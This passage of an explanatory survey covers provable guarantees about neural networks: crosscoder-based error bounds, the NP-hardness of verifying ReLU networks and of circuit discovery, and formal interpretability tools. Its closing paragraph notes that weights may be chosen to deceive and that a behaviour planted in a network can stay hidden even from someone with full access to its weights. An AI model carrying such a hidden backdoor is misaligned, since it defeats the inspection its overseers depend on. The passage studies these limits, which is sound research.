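where p runs over a full circle and s = w(a + b)/2. The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. The units' phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, and each unit's outgoing phase is nearly twice its incoming one, as the integral requires. Standard limits on the error of such sums then gave a useful bound on the layer's output, in a time proportional to the number of weights rather than the number of possible inputs.

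These proofs all needed people to work out the mechanism first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof bounds the error at each layer by multiplying the previous layer's bound by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, then adding the layer's own error. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound would exceed 10 after ten layers. The bounds are still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole language model, although they do give a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer.

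Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% and increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The penalty makes the bounds easier to calculate, but it changes only the crosscoder's description of the model.

### Why no method can be fast for every network

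*Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, the worst-case running time of any exact method therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, since 300 of them could have up to 2^300 on-off patterns. The Reluplex algorithm delays fixing a unit as on or off until it has to, and backtracks if the choice leads to a contradiction. It proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks intended for use on aircraft.

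Finding circuits is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines the problem of finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces a network's output on its own. This problem is NP-complete even for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to work for every input. It remains hard if the network's depth is limited or if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one.

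An easier goal is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit known to be essential. Researchers can do this by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues point out that popular methods of finding circuits work in much the same way. The circuits these methods find can therefore include many unnecessary units, and may fail on inputs that the researchers didn't test.

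*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits that provably match the network over a continuous range of inputs, not just on a list of test examples. The software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't match the network. The results also concern exact answers and particular kinds of circuit, so they don't rule out good estimates of average behaviour. But averages over ordinary inputs offer little protection against someone who has chosen the weights to deceive. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, even full access to a network's weights need not reveal a behaviour planted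 in it.
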